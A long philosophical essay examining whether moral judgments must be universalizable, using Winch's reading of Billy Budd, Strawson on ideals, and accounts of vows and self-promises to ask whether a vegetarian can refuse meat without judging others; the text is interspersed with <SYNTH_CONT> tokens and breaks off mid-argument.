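In *What Morality Is Not*, MacIntyre imagines a man who says that he ought to take no part in war, but that he can't criticize or condemn responsible people who do. LeMasters's *Hare on Universalizability* sets out MacIntyre's argument from such cases. Hare would not count the man's judgment as moral, because it isn't universalizable. MacIntyre answers that the man may have moral grounds for refusing to legislate for other people. He thinks Hare has written one kind of morality, the liberal kind that judges everyone by the same standard, into the meaning of the word "moral". MacIntyre says that when someone breaks Hare's rule, we may blame him for being inconsistent, but we don't find his words meaningless.

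MacIntyre also uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a French student has to choose between joining the Free French and staying home to look after his mother. He might decide that he ought to go, and still accept that another student in the same situation could stay without blame.

Don Locke, another critic of Hare, thought that this example missed the point. The student can say that it would be wrong for Louis, whose situation is just like his, to stay at home, and add that he understands Louis and doesn't blame him. His judgment would then apply to Louis too. MacIntyre's pacifist might similarly think that an eighteen-year-old conscript does wrong by fighting but has an excellent excuse.

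MacIntyre needs a different pacifist, one who thinks the conscript does nothing wrong. Writers on pacifism call this position personal pacifism, in which someone treats refusing to fight as his own calling, and distinguish it from universal pacifism, which holds that nobody may fight. Sometimes the calling comes with an office. The medieval church forbade its clergy to shed blood but allowed laymen to fight in just wars. A priest who refused to fight but blessed the soldiers was applying a rule about priests, and Hare would not have objected. The difficult case is a pacifist with no office or vow who says only that fighting is not for him.

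Philosophers may be too quick to dismiss this pacifist. Farmer argues in *Pacifism Without Right and Wrong* that they habitually misunderstand pacifism because they view it through just war theory, which is about when fighting is permissible. A man explaining why he can't kill may not be trying to answer that question.

Even so, MacIntyre's argument doesn't show that the pacifist is consistent. LeMasters seems right to object that MacIntyre never challenges Hare's premise that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. We can understand the pacifist's remark, but we can understand inconsistent remarks too. MacIntyre gives us a reason to doubt Hare's claim about the word "moral", but Sidgwick could still ask what difference between the pacifist and the conscript makes fighting wrong for only one of them. MacIntyre does say that phrases like "someone like me" and "this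 kind of situation" become vacuous in complex situations, but a difference may exist even if it is hard to describe.

Another of MacIntyre's examples is less useful to the pacifist than it looks. In 1912 Captain Oates, crippled by frostbite and slowing Scott's party on its way back from the South Pole, walked out of the tent to his death to give the others a better chance. MacIntyre says it makes no sense to assert that Oates did what he ought to have done, because he did more than duty requires. But the pacifist says that he himself *ought* not to fight. Oates is closer to the vegetarian who thinks that abstaining is admirable but optional, even for her. And Oates may not have exceeded his duty. Maclean (1984), in *What Morality is*, notes that members of Scott's expedition apparently had to declare themselves ready to sacrifice their lives in such circumstances. If so, every man in the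 tent had accepted the same obligation.

### Captain Vere

Winch takes his example from *Billy Budd*, Herman Melville's short novel about a British warship in 1797, shortly after two mutinies in the fleet. John Claggart, the master-at-arms, hates a good and popular young sailor named Billy Budd and falsely accuses him of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering the charge, and he hits Claggart once, killing him. The penalty is death, and although Captain Vere saw it happen and regards Billy as morally innocent, he persuades the court to condemn him. Billy is hanged.

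In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements*, Winch puts himself in Vere's place and finds that he could not have acted as Vere did.

1. Vere and Winch consider the same facts. Billy killed a superior officer in wartime, naval law requires his death, and he is morally innocent.
2. Both think that the law and Billy's innocence matter.
3. Vere concludes that he must condemn Billy.
4. Winch concludes that he himself could not. He doesn't mean that he would lose his nerve. He means that he would find it morally impossible.
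5. Winch nevertheless believes that Vere did what was right for Vere.
6. Condemning Billy can therefore be right for one man and wrong for another, although their situations are the same.
7. So neither man has found out what *anyone* ought to do in that situation. Each has found out something about himself, which only moral language can express.

Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes a passage in which Winch denies that a person makes an act right by believing it to be right. A captain who told himself that duty required the hanging, when he was really worried about his promotion, would presumably be mistaken. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, explains that Winch rejected universalizability only for one class of judgments, those in which a person concludes "This is what I ought to do."

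Some literary critics object to Winch's use of the story. Vaughan reports that Russell Weaver thinks the novel contains too many views of Vere's conduct, including Vere's own, to support a single moral conclusion. Peter Johnson thinks Winch takes an example from the book and leaves out its religious side. They may be right about Melville, but Winch needs only two people who could reason as he describes, and they could be real officers.

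### Would any other captain have to do the same?

The most direct reply to Winch is that Vere would disagree with him. Konstantin Kolenda argued in 1975 that if Vere's decision has any moral content, Vere must regard it as correct "for him or for any other captain" (quoted in Maclean). Vere's reasons are that he has sworn to uphold naval law and that the King's authority is at stake, and every captain in the fleet has the same reasons.

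Melville's text supports Kolenda. Vere reminds the officers that the buttons on their uniforms stand for allegiance to the King and not to nature, and he says this to get them to convict. He does not tell them that he has discovered something about himself. His speech would be strange if he thought that his reasons bound only him.

Winch could answer that Vere holds two beliefs, one about what he must do and one about what any captain must do, and that only the first is true. But Vere's belief about himself rests entirely on his oath and his post. If these don't bind other captains, it is hard to see how they bind him. Winch would have to say that Vere was right to condemn Billy for a reason Vere never mentions, namely that he is the kind of man who finds he must.

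Lilian Alweiss makes a different objection in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003). Winch used his examples to argue that the principle of universalizability is idle when we face a hard moral choice. Alweiss thinks they show the opposite, because we face a dilemma only when moral theory has failed to give us an answer. Vere would face no dilemma without a theory telling us that officers must obey the law and that nobody may kill the innocent. She also argues that Vere's duties clash because one is moral and the other political. Lynette Reid disputes this in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019), arguing that his dilemma is moral, or at least a conflict about what he ought to do, so Winch's argument keeps its force.

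Reid's reply seems sufficient on that point. A captain who asks whether to hang an innocent man because the law demands it is asking a moral question, even if one of his considerations is political. Kolenda's objection is more damaging. Two people could still disagree as Winch says, but the objection makes Vere a poor example of one of them.

### Moral incapacity

Winch's move from "I could not do it" to "it would be wrong for me" may also seem odd, because people often can't do what they ought to do. A captain who faints at the sight of a noose can't supervise a hanging, but that doesn't make it wrong for him to supervise one.

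A defender of Winch can answer that the fainting captain's incapacity is only psychological, and that he would probably be glad of a pill that cured it. Winch's incapacity is moral because it comes from his sense of what an innocent man is owed, and he would refuse a pill that let him condemn innocent men without distress. If what is right for a person depends partly on what is morally possible for him, then "I can't" can be a moral judgment and not just a report of weakness. The vegetarian is more like Winch, since she may find bacon delicious but wouldn't take a pill that stopped her caring about pigs, whereas a man who retches at the smell of bacon is like the fainting captain.

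Winch also wrote later about moral necessity. Hertzberg, in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, says Winch thought philosophers had paid too much attention to words like "duty" and "wrong". Someone can agree that he ought in principle to visit his aunt and do nothing about it, but he can't say "I must go" and mean it only in principle. One of Winch's examples is the Good Samaritan, who sees an injured man by the road and finds that he has to help. The priest and the Levite have already walked past. Hertzberg says they would not have denied that the man was in distress, and might even have endorsed a rule about helping people in distress. They differed from the Samaritan in how they responded to this man.

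The parable also shows a problem with the defence. The Levite was evidently able to walk on, but we don't conclude that walking on was right for him. We think he should have seen what the Samaritan saw. So one person's moral incapacity can explain why she is bound without showing that people who lack it are free. Winch has other grounds for excusing Vere, who was bound by an oath and had reason to fear another mutiny. We know of no comparable reason for the Levite to walk on.

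Perhaps Winch and Vere are not competing to give the correct answer. When Vere decides to condemn Billy, he is also settling what sort of man he is, and nobody else can settle that for him. Winch calls this finding something out. Meilaender (1980), writing as a Christian moralist in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?*, thinks it can be called a discovery or a decision, because the two are inseparable in such choices. This describes well what it is like to make a serious choice, but it does not show that the choice is right, since a person can also learn a great deal about himself by making the wrong one.

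### Doers and viewers

Thomas wants to agree with Winch that both men can be right, but not that their characters explain why. He thinks the values in a situation are the same for everyone, but people differ in whether they would be doing the act or only looking on. He adapts this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who says Desdemona's death is a worse state of affairs from Othello's point of view than from a spectator's, because Othello murders her. Thomas thinks her death is equally bad from every point of view, but that Othello has a special reason not to kill her because he would be the killer.

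According to Thomas, an officer who says "I just can't do it" may have a good reason, but it comes from his position, so anyone in that position would have it too. Thomas insists on this partly because a person who refused to act merely because of who he is would seem self-absorbed.

Thomas's solution doesn't fit Winch's example very well. When Winch says that he could not condemn Billy, he is imagining himself as the captain, not as a spectator. He and the captain both consider the act as the person who would perform it, and they still reach opposite conclusions. Thomas's account also does little to explain how the vegetarian could be bound when her brother is not. It would explain why she has a special reason not to eat meat herself, beyond her reasons for wishing that nobody did. But her brother has the same special reason not to eat his steak, since he is the one eating it.

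Thomas discusses an alternative from David Wiggins. Several values are at stake in Billy's case, and nothing fixes exactly how much weight each should have. Two people who recognize all the same values may weigh them differently without either being mistaken. Thomas objects that there might still be a single best judgment about what to do. Using Wiggins's idea to defend a personal morality raises a further problem, because if the values leave the matter open, both choices seem permissible. The vegetarian could conclude that she *may* give up meat and that her brother may eat it, but she thinks that she *must* give it up.

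### If character counts

A more conciliatory reply to Winch treats a person's character as a relevant feature of the case. Anyone in Vere's position with Vere's character ought to condemn Billy, but anyone in that position with Winch's character ought not to. Both principles are universal, and Sidgwick could accept them, since he compared people's natures as well as their circumstances. An onlooker could then say that Vere did right, though he himself would have acted differently, which is what Winch wanted to say.

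This raises the question of what remains of universalizability. Locke had already complained that Hare's version amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. He imagined a man called Nimrod Q. Poindexter who claims that he should rule because people with that name ought to rule. The reason may be ridiculous, but Locke thought that logic alone can't exclude it. Meilaender has a similar worry about Captain Oates. W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, supposed that Oates would have blamed anyone in his position who stayed in the tent. Meilaender allows that Oates might have thought this of a man who shared all his ideals, ranked them in the same order and had committed himself to the same way of life. But if "in his position" means all that, the requirement to universalize has hardly any force, and it is unclear whether another man could have committed himself to quite that life.

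The principle does lose much of its practical use. It no longer protects much against wishful thinking, because a man can always say that he is not the sort of person who finds an act impossible. A sentry who deserts could say that he is a coward and that the duty to stay falls on braver men.

We don't accept this from the sentry, though, because the difference between him and the other sentries, while real, isn't a reasonable ground for a difference in their duties. The principle therefore isn't empty, since someone who appeals to character still has to provide such a ground. Winch's horror at condemning an innocent man seems a much better candidate than cowardice, because it is a response to something that matters morally.

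Philosophers still disagree about whether Winch was right. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) maintains that nobody has refuted him. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives in a sense, but calls this neither an unqualified victory nor an inspiring result. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the outcome. If character can be a relevant difference, Winch was wrong to say that the two men's situations have no relevant difference, but right that two people can face the same facts and have opposite duties. The vegetarian needs only the claim about duties. Her opponents are people like Kolenda and Thomas, who deny that character makes this kind of difference.

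### What the vegetarian can take from Winch

On Winch's account, when the vegetarian looks at the menu and thinks "I mustn't", she may be finding out what she can and can't bring herself to do to an animal. This would be a moral discovery, which she could be right about, rather than a report of her tastes. She need not be laying down a law for everyone in the restaurant.

Meilaender comes even closer to her case. He thinks that a person can say he ought to give up meat twice a week, because other people are hungry or because it is a useful discipline, without thinking that everyone else ought to. In his view, only certain fundamental duties bind everyone. He asks us to imagine that Captain Oates had killed his companions to make his own food last longer. We would condemn anyone who did that, whatever their ideals.

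But the vegetarian gives up meat because of what happens to the animals, not as a discipline. If raising and killing a pig for food breaks a fundamental duty, the freedom Meilaender describes does not allow her brother to eat pork either. If it breaks no such duty, she has to explain why she is so sure that she herself must not eat it. She therefore has to decide what people owe to pigs before she can use Meilaender's distinction.

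Winch's example also differs from hers because Vere has a serious moral reason to condemn Billy, and whichever way he decides, he will fail in something important. If Vere had condemned Billy because a longer trial would have made him late for dinner, Winch would surely not have said that this was right for Vere, however sincerely Vere believed it. The vegetarian's brother has no such moral reason to choose a steak over a mushroom risotto, since he would fail nobody by choosing the risotto.

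The vegetarian's brother might sometimes be in a position more like Vere's. Suppose their dying grandmother has spent the day cooking the lamb she made for them every Easter when they were children. He eats it because he can't bear to hurt her. His sister can't eat it, even for her grandmother's sake. Each can see what the other is responding to and may think the other did the right thing. Winch's argument could justify the vegetarian in saying that her brother did the right thing at that meal, but it gives her no reason to say the same when he eats a steak on an ordinary day.

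## Can an ideal or a vow bind only the person who holds it?

The vegetarian may be able to answer Sidgwick by citing something besides her character. Suppose she has adopted an ideal of living gently among animals, or has sworn never to eat meat, and her brother has done neither. This difference between them is real, and easier to describe than the one between Winch and Captain Vere. Whether that difference explains why she must refuse the steak and he needn't depends on where an ideal or a vow gets its authority.

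### Strawson on ideals and social rules

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that people's ideals differ and ought to differ. *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (Strawson, 1961) begins with the pictures people form of an ideal life, such as a life of service to others, honour, ascetic retreat, power, luxury or closeness to nature. These pictures guide very important choices, and they conflict. The same person may find one irresistible in the morning and another by evening, perhaps because of what she has been reading.

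A person can live steadily by one ideal while strongly wishing that other people live by incompatible ones. A monk, for example, might be glad that other people are opera singers. Strawson rejects as intolerable any doctrine that the ideal life is the same for everyone. He calls the part of life that concerns such ideals the region of the ethical, and says that it contains "truths but no truth". His example is a meeting between Bertrand Russell and D. H. Lawrence, who tried to sympathize with each other and failed. An onlooker can say both that Russell is right, because he speaks for civilization, and that Lawrence is right, because he speaks for life.

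For Strawson, morality starts from the fact that people can't live together, let alone pursue ideals, unless most of them keep some rules. On what he calls the minimal conception, morality is just keeping such rules, a kind of public convenience. Its basic element is a demand that a society makes on someone because of his membership or position in it, and backs with its approval and power. But a slave whose masters enforce rules purely for their own benefit is hardly under a moral obligation to obey. Strawson therefore adds two conditions. A moral demand must belong to a system that also makes demands on others in the person's interest, and people generally must acknowledge some obligations under that system.

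Ideals and social rules depend on each other. An ideal of personal honour makes little sense without a society, and a society needs rules. Ideals also shape rules, as when a military caste enforces a code that expresses its idea of honour. For some people, doing one's duty is itself the ideal. Ideals and rules can also conflict, since a person's obligations may keep her from the life she most admires.

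If the vegetarian's value is an ideal in this sense, her brother can live by an ideal of lavish hospitality without breaking any rule she could hold him to. If she joined a religious community whose members all gave up meat, the members could demand this of one another, but she still couldn't demand it of her brother. Strawson would object only if she tried to make her ideal a rule for everyone. He describes anyone who values a diversity of ideals as "the natural, though perhaps the sympathetic, enemy" of people who try to do this.

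But Strawson doesn't let each person decide what counts as an ideal. He thinks that almost any moral system must protect certain basic interests, including the interest in not suffering physical injury. It is unclear whether this covers pigs, since they can't acknowledge anyone's claims and a system of reciprocal demands seems to leave them out. But Strawson also says that people criticize their society's rules by extending ideas the society already accepts, such as humanity. An objection to the way farmers keep pigs could easily extend an idea in this way. A vegetarian who makes that objection is criticizing the common morality rather than describing the life she finds most attractive.

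Ideals also shouldn't all be treated alike. The Gifford Lectures' *Liberal Humanism* points out that Strawson's examples answer different questions. Someone drawn to asceticism may think it suits her temperament without thinking anyone else should take it up. Her ideal may answer the question "How shall I live?", and the lecture calls such ideals vocational. But someone devoted to loving others is answering "How should a person live?", and could hardly regard her answer as a private preference.

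So calling the vegetarian's value an ideal doesn't show that it is personal. If she gave up meat because a plain diet suits her contemplative nature, she has a vocational ideal. But if she thinks a decent human being is gentle with animals, her brother falls short of her ideal even if he breaks no rule. The Gifford lecture also argues that ideals are more open to argument than Strawson allows, since nobody would take a picture of human life seriously if it ignored hunger or death. In that case, she and her brother can reasonably ask each other to defend their ideals.

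### Guilt without blame

Strawson followed this paper in 1962 with "Freedom and Resentment", a much more famous lecture about how we respond to the good or ill will people show one another. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024) read the two together in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*. They argue that indignation rests on a demand that a group sanctions, so other members of the group can share it, while resentment can rest on a demand that is only one's own. For example, a man with an ideal of refined manners may resent a younger companion who doesn't open a restaurant door for him, even though no group he belongs to requires it.

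De Mesel and Cuypers divide guilt in the same way. A person may feel moral guilt for breaking a rule she shares with others, and non-moral guilt for failing to live up to her own ideal. They think that Strawson reserves blame for moral failures. According to Dill and Darwall, if the vegetarian's guilt about a sausage is appropriate, then anyone may blame her. But if De Mesel and Cuypers are right about Strawson, then Strawson can say that her guilt makes sense even though her brother has no grounds to blame her.

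The drawback is that the standard she has failed is not a moral one in Strawson's sense, though she might call it ethical instead and not care much about the word. In practice, having an ideal of her own also doesn't guarantee that she will expect nothing of other people. A demand can be personal and still be a demand on someone else, as the man at the restaurant door shows. The vegetarian could resent her brother for grilling sausages at her birthday party because it affronted her ideal, without thinking that he had broken any rule.

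### Hare's liberal and his fanatic

Hare leaves much less room for ideals that bind only the people who hold them. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) distinguishes people's interests from ideals of human excellence as grounds for judging what it is best to do. He holds that value judgments in general are universalizable, including those about works of art and those based on ideals. On his view, if the vegetarian thinks it finer to live without killing, she must think it finer for anyone relevantly like her, so adopting the ideal does not limit its scope to her.

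He concedes that when ideals conflict and nobody's interests are at stake, we can't do much by argument. His example, as the Gifford lecture recounts it, is a woman who earns her living by striptease. Everyone involved gets what they want, so people who call this immoral aren't thinking of harm to anyone's interests. They are more likely to call it degrading.

When interests are at stake, Hare relies on his test of reversing the roles, which a fanatic can pass. The main example in *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book (Hare, 1963), is a fascist who tramples on other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal. A Nazi passes the test by sincerely agreeing that he himself should die if he turns out to be Jewish, though Hare believes such people are rare.

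The liberal has ideals too, but gives weight to other people's. Hare reasons that anyone with an ideal has an interest in being free to pursue it, and the liberal counts this interest along with the rest. He may even think that a diversity of ideals is good in itself. When one person's ideal interferes with another's, he looks for a fair division of the advantages and disadvantages. His own ideal doesn't require him to tolerate intolerance, so he doesn't have to tolerate the fanatic.

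A vegetarian could be a liberal of this kind. She would think a life without meat is better for her brother too, but would leave him to pursue his own ideal of good food. This is closer to tolerance as Forst describes it than to a personal morality, because her ideal applies to her brother even though she doesn't press it on him.

She might also be wrong that her reason is an ideal. Suppose a car kills a deer, and a neighbour offers her some of the venison. Eating it would harm no animal. If she refuses because she finds eating flesh coarse, she has an ideal, and a liberal can live alongside people who don't share it. If she accepts, her concern was probably for the interests of animals, and Hare's liberal is not entitled to ignore those interests for the sake of her brother's ideal of good food.

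### Existential commitments

Gibbard leaves more room for a commitment that is one's own. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he distinguishes accepting a norm that one thinks reason requires everyone to accept from making an existential commitment. A person who makes an existential commitment accepts a norm as a choice about what kind of person to be, and she doesn't think that reason dictates the choice. Someone else could choose differently without making a mistake.

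Two vegetarians might therefore keep the same diet and feel equally bad after a lapse, but disagree about a man who has never felt bad about eating meat. One thinks he is failing to see something he ought to see, while the other thinks he has chosen a different sort of life. The second vegetarian's state of mind is coherent, and Gibbard can describe it without attributing to her a vow or an unusual character.

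However, she must also accept that she could have eaten meat without fault if she had chosen a different life. One way to test whether she believes this is to ask her about the bacon she ate at nineteen, before she had made any commitment. If she thinks she was wrong to eat it, she is applying her standard to someone who hadn't adopted it, and she can hardly exempt her brother on the ground that he hasn't adopted it either. But she may only wish she had given up meat sooner, without thinking she did wrong.

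### Saints and heroes

In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), J. O. Urmson discussed people who believe they have a duty to do something that nobody else could demand of them. He complained that moral philosophers sorted all acts into duties, wrongs and morally indifferent acts. This left no place for acts such as a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, or a doctor volunteering to work in a city struck by plague. No officer could decently have ordered the soldier to jump, and if the soldier had stayed where he was, nobody could have told him that he ought to have jumped.

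*Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'* replies that the threefold division is defensible and that Urmson makes it look less plausible than it need be. The more interesting problem here is that heroes may believe they are doing their duty. The doctor may feel that he has to go, and a soldier who survived might say that he only did his duty. Urmson accepted that the act may look like a duty to the person who does it, but denied that it is one. He thought that duties should be within the reach of ordinary people and that we should be able to demand them of one another, while we can only hope for anything beyond them.

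On this view, the hero is mistaken in thinking he was bound to jump, though nobody would want to correct him. A Kantian would accept his claim and conclude that if he was bound to jump, so was every other soldier equally near the grenade.

It is hard to explain how one soldier could be bound to sacrifice his life when others in his position are not. The obvious reason why nobody may demand it of the others is that they would die. But he would die too, so if that reason frees them, it seems to free him. To say that he was bound and they weren't, we would need some further fact about him, such as a promise he had made. A vegetarian who thinks that abstaining from meat is optional for everyone else but not for her faces the same difficulty, though far less is at stake. Unless she can point to some further fact about herself, her "must" may only express how strongly abstaining appeals to her.

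### Promises to oneself

A vow could explain why an ideal binds one person and not others, since only that person made the vow. But philosophers have long doubted that anyone can bind herself. If you promise a friend a lift, the friend can release you from the promise. If you promise yourself to go running, you can release yourself whenever you like, so it is hard to see how you were ever bound. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that can bind can release", and concluded that a person bound only to himself is not bound.

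Marcus Singer, an American philosopher, extended this doubt in 1959 to every duty that a person might owe herself. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out Singer's three premises, which go roughly as follows:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

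In the vegetarian's case, A and B are the same person. If she owes it to herself not to eat meat, the first two premises imply that she can release herself from that duty, but the third rules this out. It follows that she doesn't owe this to herself.

The best reply seems to be to reject the third premise. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, observes that the friend who wants a lift can also release you at will, and nobody concludes from this that you aren't bound. You are bound until the friend releases you, and the same should hold when you have the power to release yourself. Muñoz extends this reply to duties to oneself in general, and compares it with G. A. Cohen's criticism of Hobbes. A king who can repeal any law still has to obey a law that covers him until he repeals it, although he has little ground to complain about it.

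If this is right, breaking a vow is different from withdrawing it. A vegetarian breaks her vow if she eats a sausage while telling herself that it doesn't count, but she releases herself from it if she decides after a month's thought to give up vegetarianism and then orders a steak. Rosati draws this distinction for a smoker who has promised herself to quit. She also faces the objection that such promises would be of little use even if we could make them. According to the Prindle Institute's *New Year's Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising*, she thinks that they support our sense of authority over our own lives, which we undermine by breaking them.

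In *Promises to the Self*, Habib likewise rejects the conventional view that we can't make promises to ourselves. He considers duties that people can escape on their own, such as a professor's duty to grade papers, which ends if the professor resigns.

### Vows without exceptions

These replies make self-release look possible, but a promise that someone can cancel at any moment may not bind her much. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, Liberman thinks that a vow must bind more firmly, and doubts that Rosati's and Habib's arguments succeed. She therefore treats a vow as a kind of resolution that admits no excuses. A vow not to drink for a month would forbid accepting a glass of champagne even when refusing would deeply offend a friend's mother, whereas an ordinary resolution would allow it.

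It would be foolish to bind yourself like this no matter how much you might change. Liberman's solution is that a rational vow allows no exceptions, but applies only while the person keeps a certain role or identity. For example, Dana vows to give away 70 percent of her income because she is an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible with her money. If she comes to believe after careful reflection that effective altruism demands too much, she can give up that identity, and the vow no longer applies to her. Liberman compares her to a cyclist in a town that bans riding on the pavement, who can escape the ban without breaking it by moving onto the road.

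So the vegetarian's vow could bind her strictly for as long as she identifies as someone who doesn't eat animals. But Liberman doesn't think breaking a private vow is in itself morally wrong. She imagines Alma, a graduate student who is tempted to quit before an exam. If Alma has promised her friend Bart that she will stay, she wrongs him by leaving. If she has only made a private vow, she may be weak-willed or foolish to leave, but she wrongs nobody.

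Liberman allows that breaking a vow can deserve moral criticism when the vow concerns a moral matter, such as a vow to stop eating meat for ethical reasons. But the moral part of the criticism seems to come from the vegetarian's ethical reasons, which she had before she made the vow, so Liberman's point helps her less than it first appears.

She could avoid some of these problems by making her promise to somebody else. If she promises a dying friend never to eat meat again, she can't release herself, and after the friend's death perhaps nobody can. But then she must avoid meat because she owes it to her friend, which is not what most vegetarians mean when they say they can't eat animals.

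### Can a commitment create a reason?

Even a firm resolution may not give anyone a reason to act. If you resolve to cut off your thumb at noon, you don't seem to have any more reason to do it than before. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun responds by arguing that a resolution does give a person an additional reason, much as a promise does. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, thinks that merely intending to do something creates no reason to do it, but that a commitment can.

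Chang's main example is a commitment to a person. Harry is in hospital with a full bedpan, and no nurse is in sight. If you are only casually involved with him, you may reasonably think that emptying it is the nurses' job. If you have committed yourself to him, your commitment may give you a special and even urgent reason to empty it yourself. In Chang's view, you commit yourself to Harry by willing his interests to be reasons for you, much as you can stipulate the meaning of an invented word. She thinks the same is true of commitments to projects, such as helping to save the whales.

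Chang calls the reasons we create in this way private. Your commitment to Harry gives nobody else a reason to empty his bedpan. She says these reasons are not universalizable, in the sense that they aren't reasons for everyone, though she allows that people in exactly the same circumstances could have exactly the same reasons. This seems to be what the vegetarian needs, since she could commit herself to animals as other people commit themselves to Harry, and so acquire reasons that her brother lacks.

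But Chang limits what the will can do. Many of our reasons are given, meaning that we have them whatever we will. Her standard example is the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering. We can create further reasons only when the given ones don't fully settle what we have most reason to do, or by how much. If the given reasons favor one option, a created reason can never make another option better. Suppose a cancer researcher is close to making a vaccine and, all things considered, has most reason to keep both her kidneys. Committing herself to Harry may weaken the case for keeping them, but it can't make giving him one the better choice.

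Now suppose the given reasons already favour refusing meat, because the animals suffer unnecessarily. Those reasons also favour her brother's refusing it, unless his situation is different. Her commitment only adds to a case that was already good enough for both of them.

Suppose instead that the given reasons leave the matter open. Perhaps the meat comes from animals that lived well and died painlessly, and sharing the family's meals matters too. Her commitment could then give her most reason to refuse the meat without giving him most reason to refuse it, and Chang could explain why. This is probably the best account of how a personal morality could work, but a vegetarian can use it only if she thinks that what happens to the animals doesn't settle the question.

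Her commitment might also be fairly easy to give up. Chang says that a person can withdraw a commitment at will, but that leaving Harry may have serious consequences once he relies on her. A teenager devoted to a distant celebrity can stop with almost no consequences, because the celebrity never relied on the teenager. The same is true of a vegetarian and a pig on a farm she has never visited, but not if she runs a sanctuary where the pig relies on her for food.

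### One rule for everyone who has vowed

The vegetarian can appeal to a vow without violating universalizability, whatever gives vows their force. As before, let v be the vegetarian and b her brother, and let O(x) mean "x ought not to eat meat". Let W(x) mean "x has vowed not to eat meat, and the vow still applies".

1. For every person x, if W(x), then O(x).
2. W(v).
3. Therefore O(v).
4. Not W(b).

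Line 1 mentions no particular person, so Hare could accept it. Sidgwick could hardly deny that a vow is a reasonable ground for a difference in duties, if vows bind anyone at all. The vegetarian must agree that her brother would be bound too if he made the same vow, but line 1 requires nothing of him until he does.

Strawson thought this kind of manoeuvre rather futile. We could say that a rule for Samoan witch-doctors applies to all human beings if they are witch-doctors in a society like Samoa's, but there seems to be little point in saying so. The vegetarian does have a reason to say that her rule applies to anyone who has made a vow like hers, because her critics accuse her of judging similar cases differently, and her vow makes the cases different.

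She can try the same argument with her ideal and say that anyone devoted to living gently among animals ought not to eat them. This is universal too, but Sidgwick would have more questions about it than about the vow. We ordinarily take a vow to bind the person who makes it. It is less clear why devotion to an ideal should bind someone to it, and not just make her want to live by it.

### The reason for the vow

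The argument from the vow shows only that her brother has no duty arising from a vow. He may still have a duty for another reason, since line 1 doesn't imply that people who have made no vow may eat meat. Someone who swears never to torture anybody takes on a commitment that most of us haven't, but the rest of us still aren't free to torture people. Liberman discusses a case of Rosati's in which a person promises not to torture a third party and is then released from the promise. He still must not torture the third party, because he owes that person this duty whatever he has promised anyone else.

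Some people make a vow for reasons that apply to few others. In one of Liberman's examples, someone stops drinking in solidarity with a pregnant partner, which gives the neighbours no reason to stop. Other people make vows for reasons that apply much more widely. Liberman's Christina, a young Southern Baptist, vows to abstain from sex before marriage because she believes it is wrong for everyone, whatever their religion. Her unmarried friends would not break a vow by having sex, but she thinks they would still be doing wrong.

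A vegetarian who gave up meat as a spiritual discipline is like the person who stopped drinking. One who gave it up because pigs suffer has a reason more like Christina's. If this second vegetarian eats a ham sandwich, she breaks a vow or falls short of an ideal, and her brother doesn't when he eats one. But the pig suffered just as much for his sandwich, and her vow or ideal doesn't explain why that suffering should count against her eating ham but not against his.

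## Is it consistent to refuse meat on moral grounds and not judge those who eat it?

Someone who fasts for religious reasons can easily excuse people who don't, because her reason concerns herself and her God, and her neighbour hurts nobody by eating lunch. A vegetarian's reason concerns the pig, which suffers just as much whoever eats it. Neither she nor her brother can give permission on the pig's behalf. So when she tells him that he may eat pork if he likes, she is taking a view about what he may do to a third party, as well as leaving him to run his own life.

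We would find this odd in other cases. Suppose a man says he would never beat his dog because it would hurt the dog, but that other people do nothing wrong by beating theirs. We would suspect that he didn't mean it, or that the dog's pain wasn't his real reason.

The vegetarian could accept that her brother does wrong by eating meat and not say so. To deny that he does wrong, she has to claim that she is less sure than she sounds, that his situation differs from hers, that she isn't strictly obliged to abstain either, or that her reason isn't just the harm to the pig.

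### The case that the argument binds everyone

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues against all of this in a set of dialogues between a vegan student and a friend who eats meat. The vegan argues that it is wrong to inflict severe suffering for minor benefits, that factory farms do so, and that people who buy from these farms pay them to do it. The vegan thinks these premises hold under any reasonable ethical theory, so we needn't first settle whether animals have rights. If the premises are true, buying from factory farms is wrong for everyone who can easily buy something else.

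The friend protests that giving up meat is too hard. The vegan asks whether he would order a vegetarian dish if someone paid him $20. He would, which suggests that giving up meat isn't very hard. He also wouldn't pay $20 for a bite of someone else's steak, however much he craved it, whereas an addict would pay a great deal for a fix.

The friend then asks why vegans can't keep their views to themselves, as most of us do about our neighbours' marriages. The vegan answers that animals can't speak up for themselves, unlike many victims of past injustices. When American soldiers killed the unarmed inhabitants of the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968, it was not enough for a soldier to decline to shoot; he should at least have told the others to stop. The vegan adds that most people go along with whatever those around them approve of, so a practice will continue if the people who object to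 it say nothing.

This comparison assumes that the other soldiers were doing wrong, so it can't show that the vegetarian's standard applies to her brother. But it does make the common compromise of disapproving in silence harder to defend. If she thinks her brother is helping to cause great suffering, she needs a better reason to say nothing than not wanting to spoil dinner.

### Thinking it wrong and saying nothing

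One possible reason is that judging other people is bad for the person who does it. Dean (2012), in *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism*, finds an argument for this in Kant, who is better known for being strict. Moralism is roughly the habit of judging others too often or too harshly. The argument goes as follows:

1. People naturally look after their own interests, which is harmless in itself.
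2. But they measure how well they are doing by comparing themselves with others, and so come to want to be superior.
3. This encourages them to put their own wishes above morality, which Kant calls self-conceit and regards as the root of bad character.
4. A feeling of respect for the moral law counteracts self-conceit, and the example of a good person can arouse this feeling.
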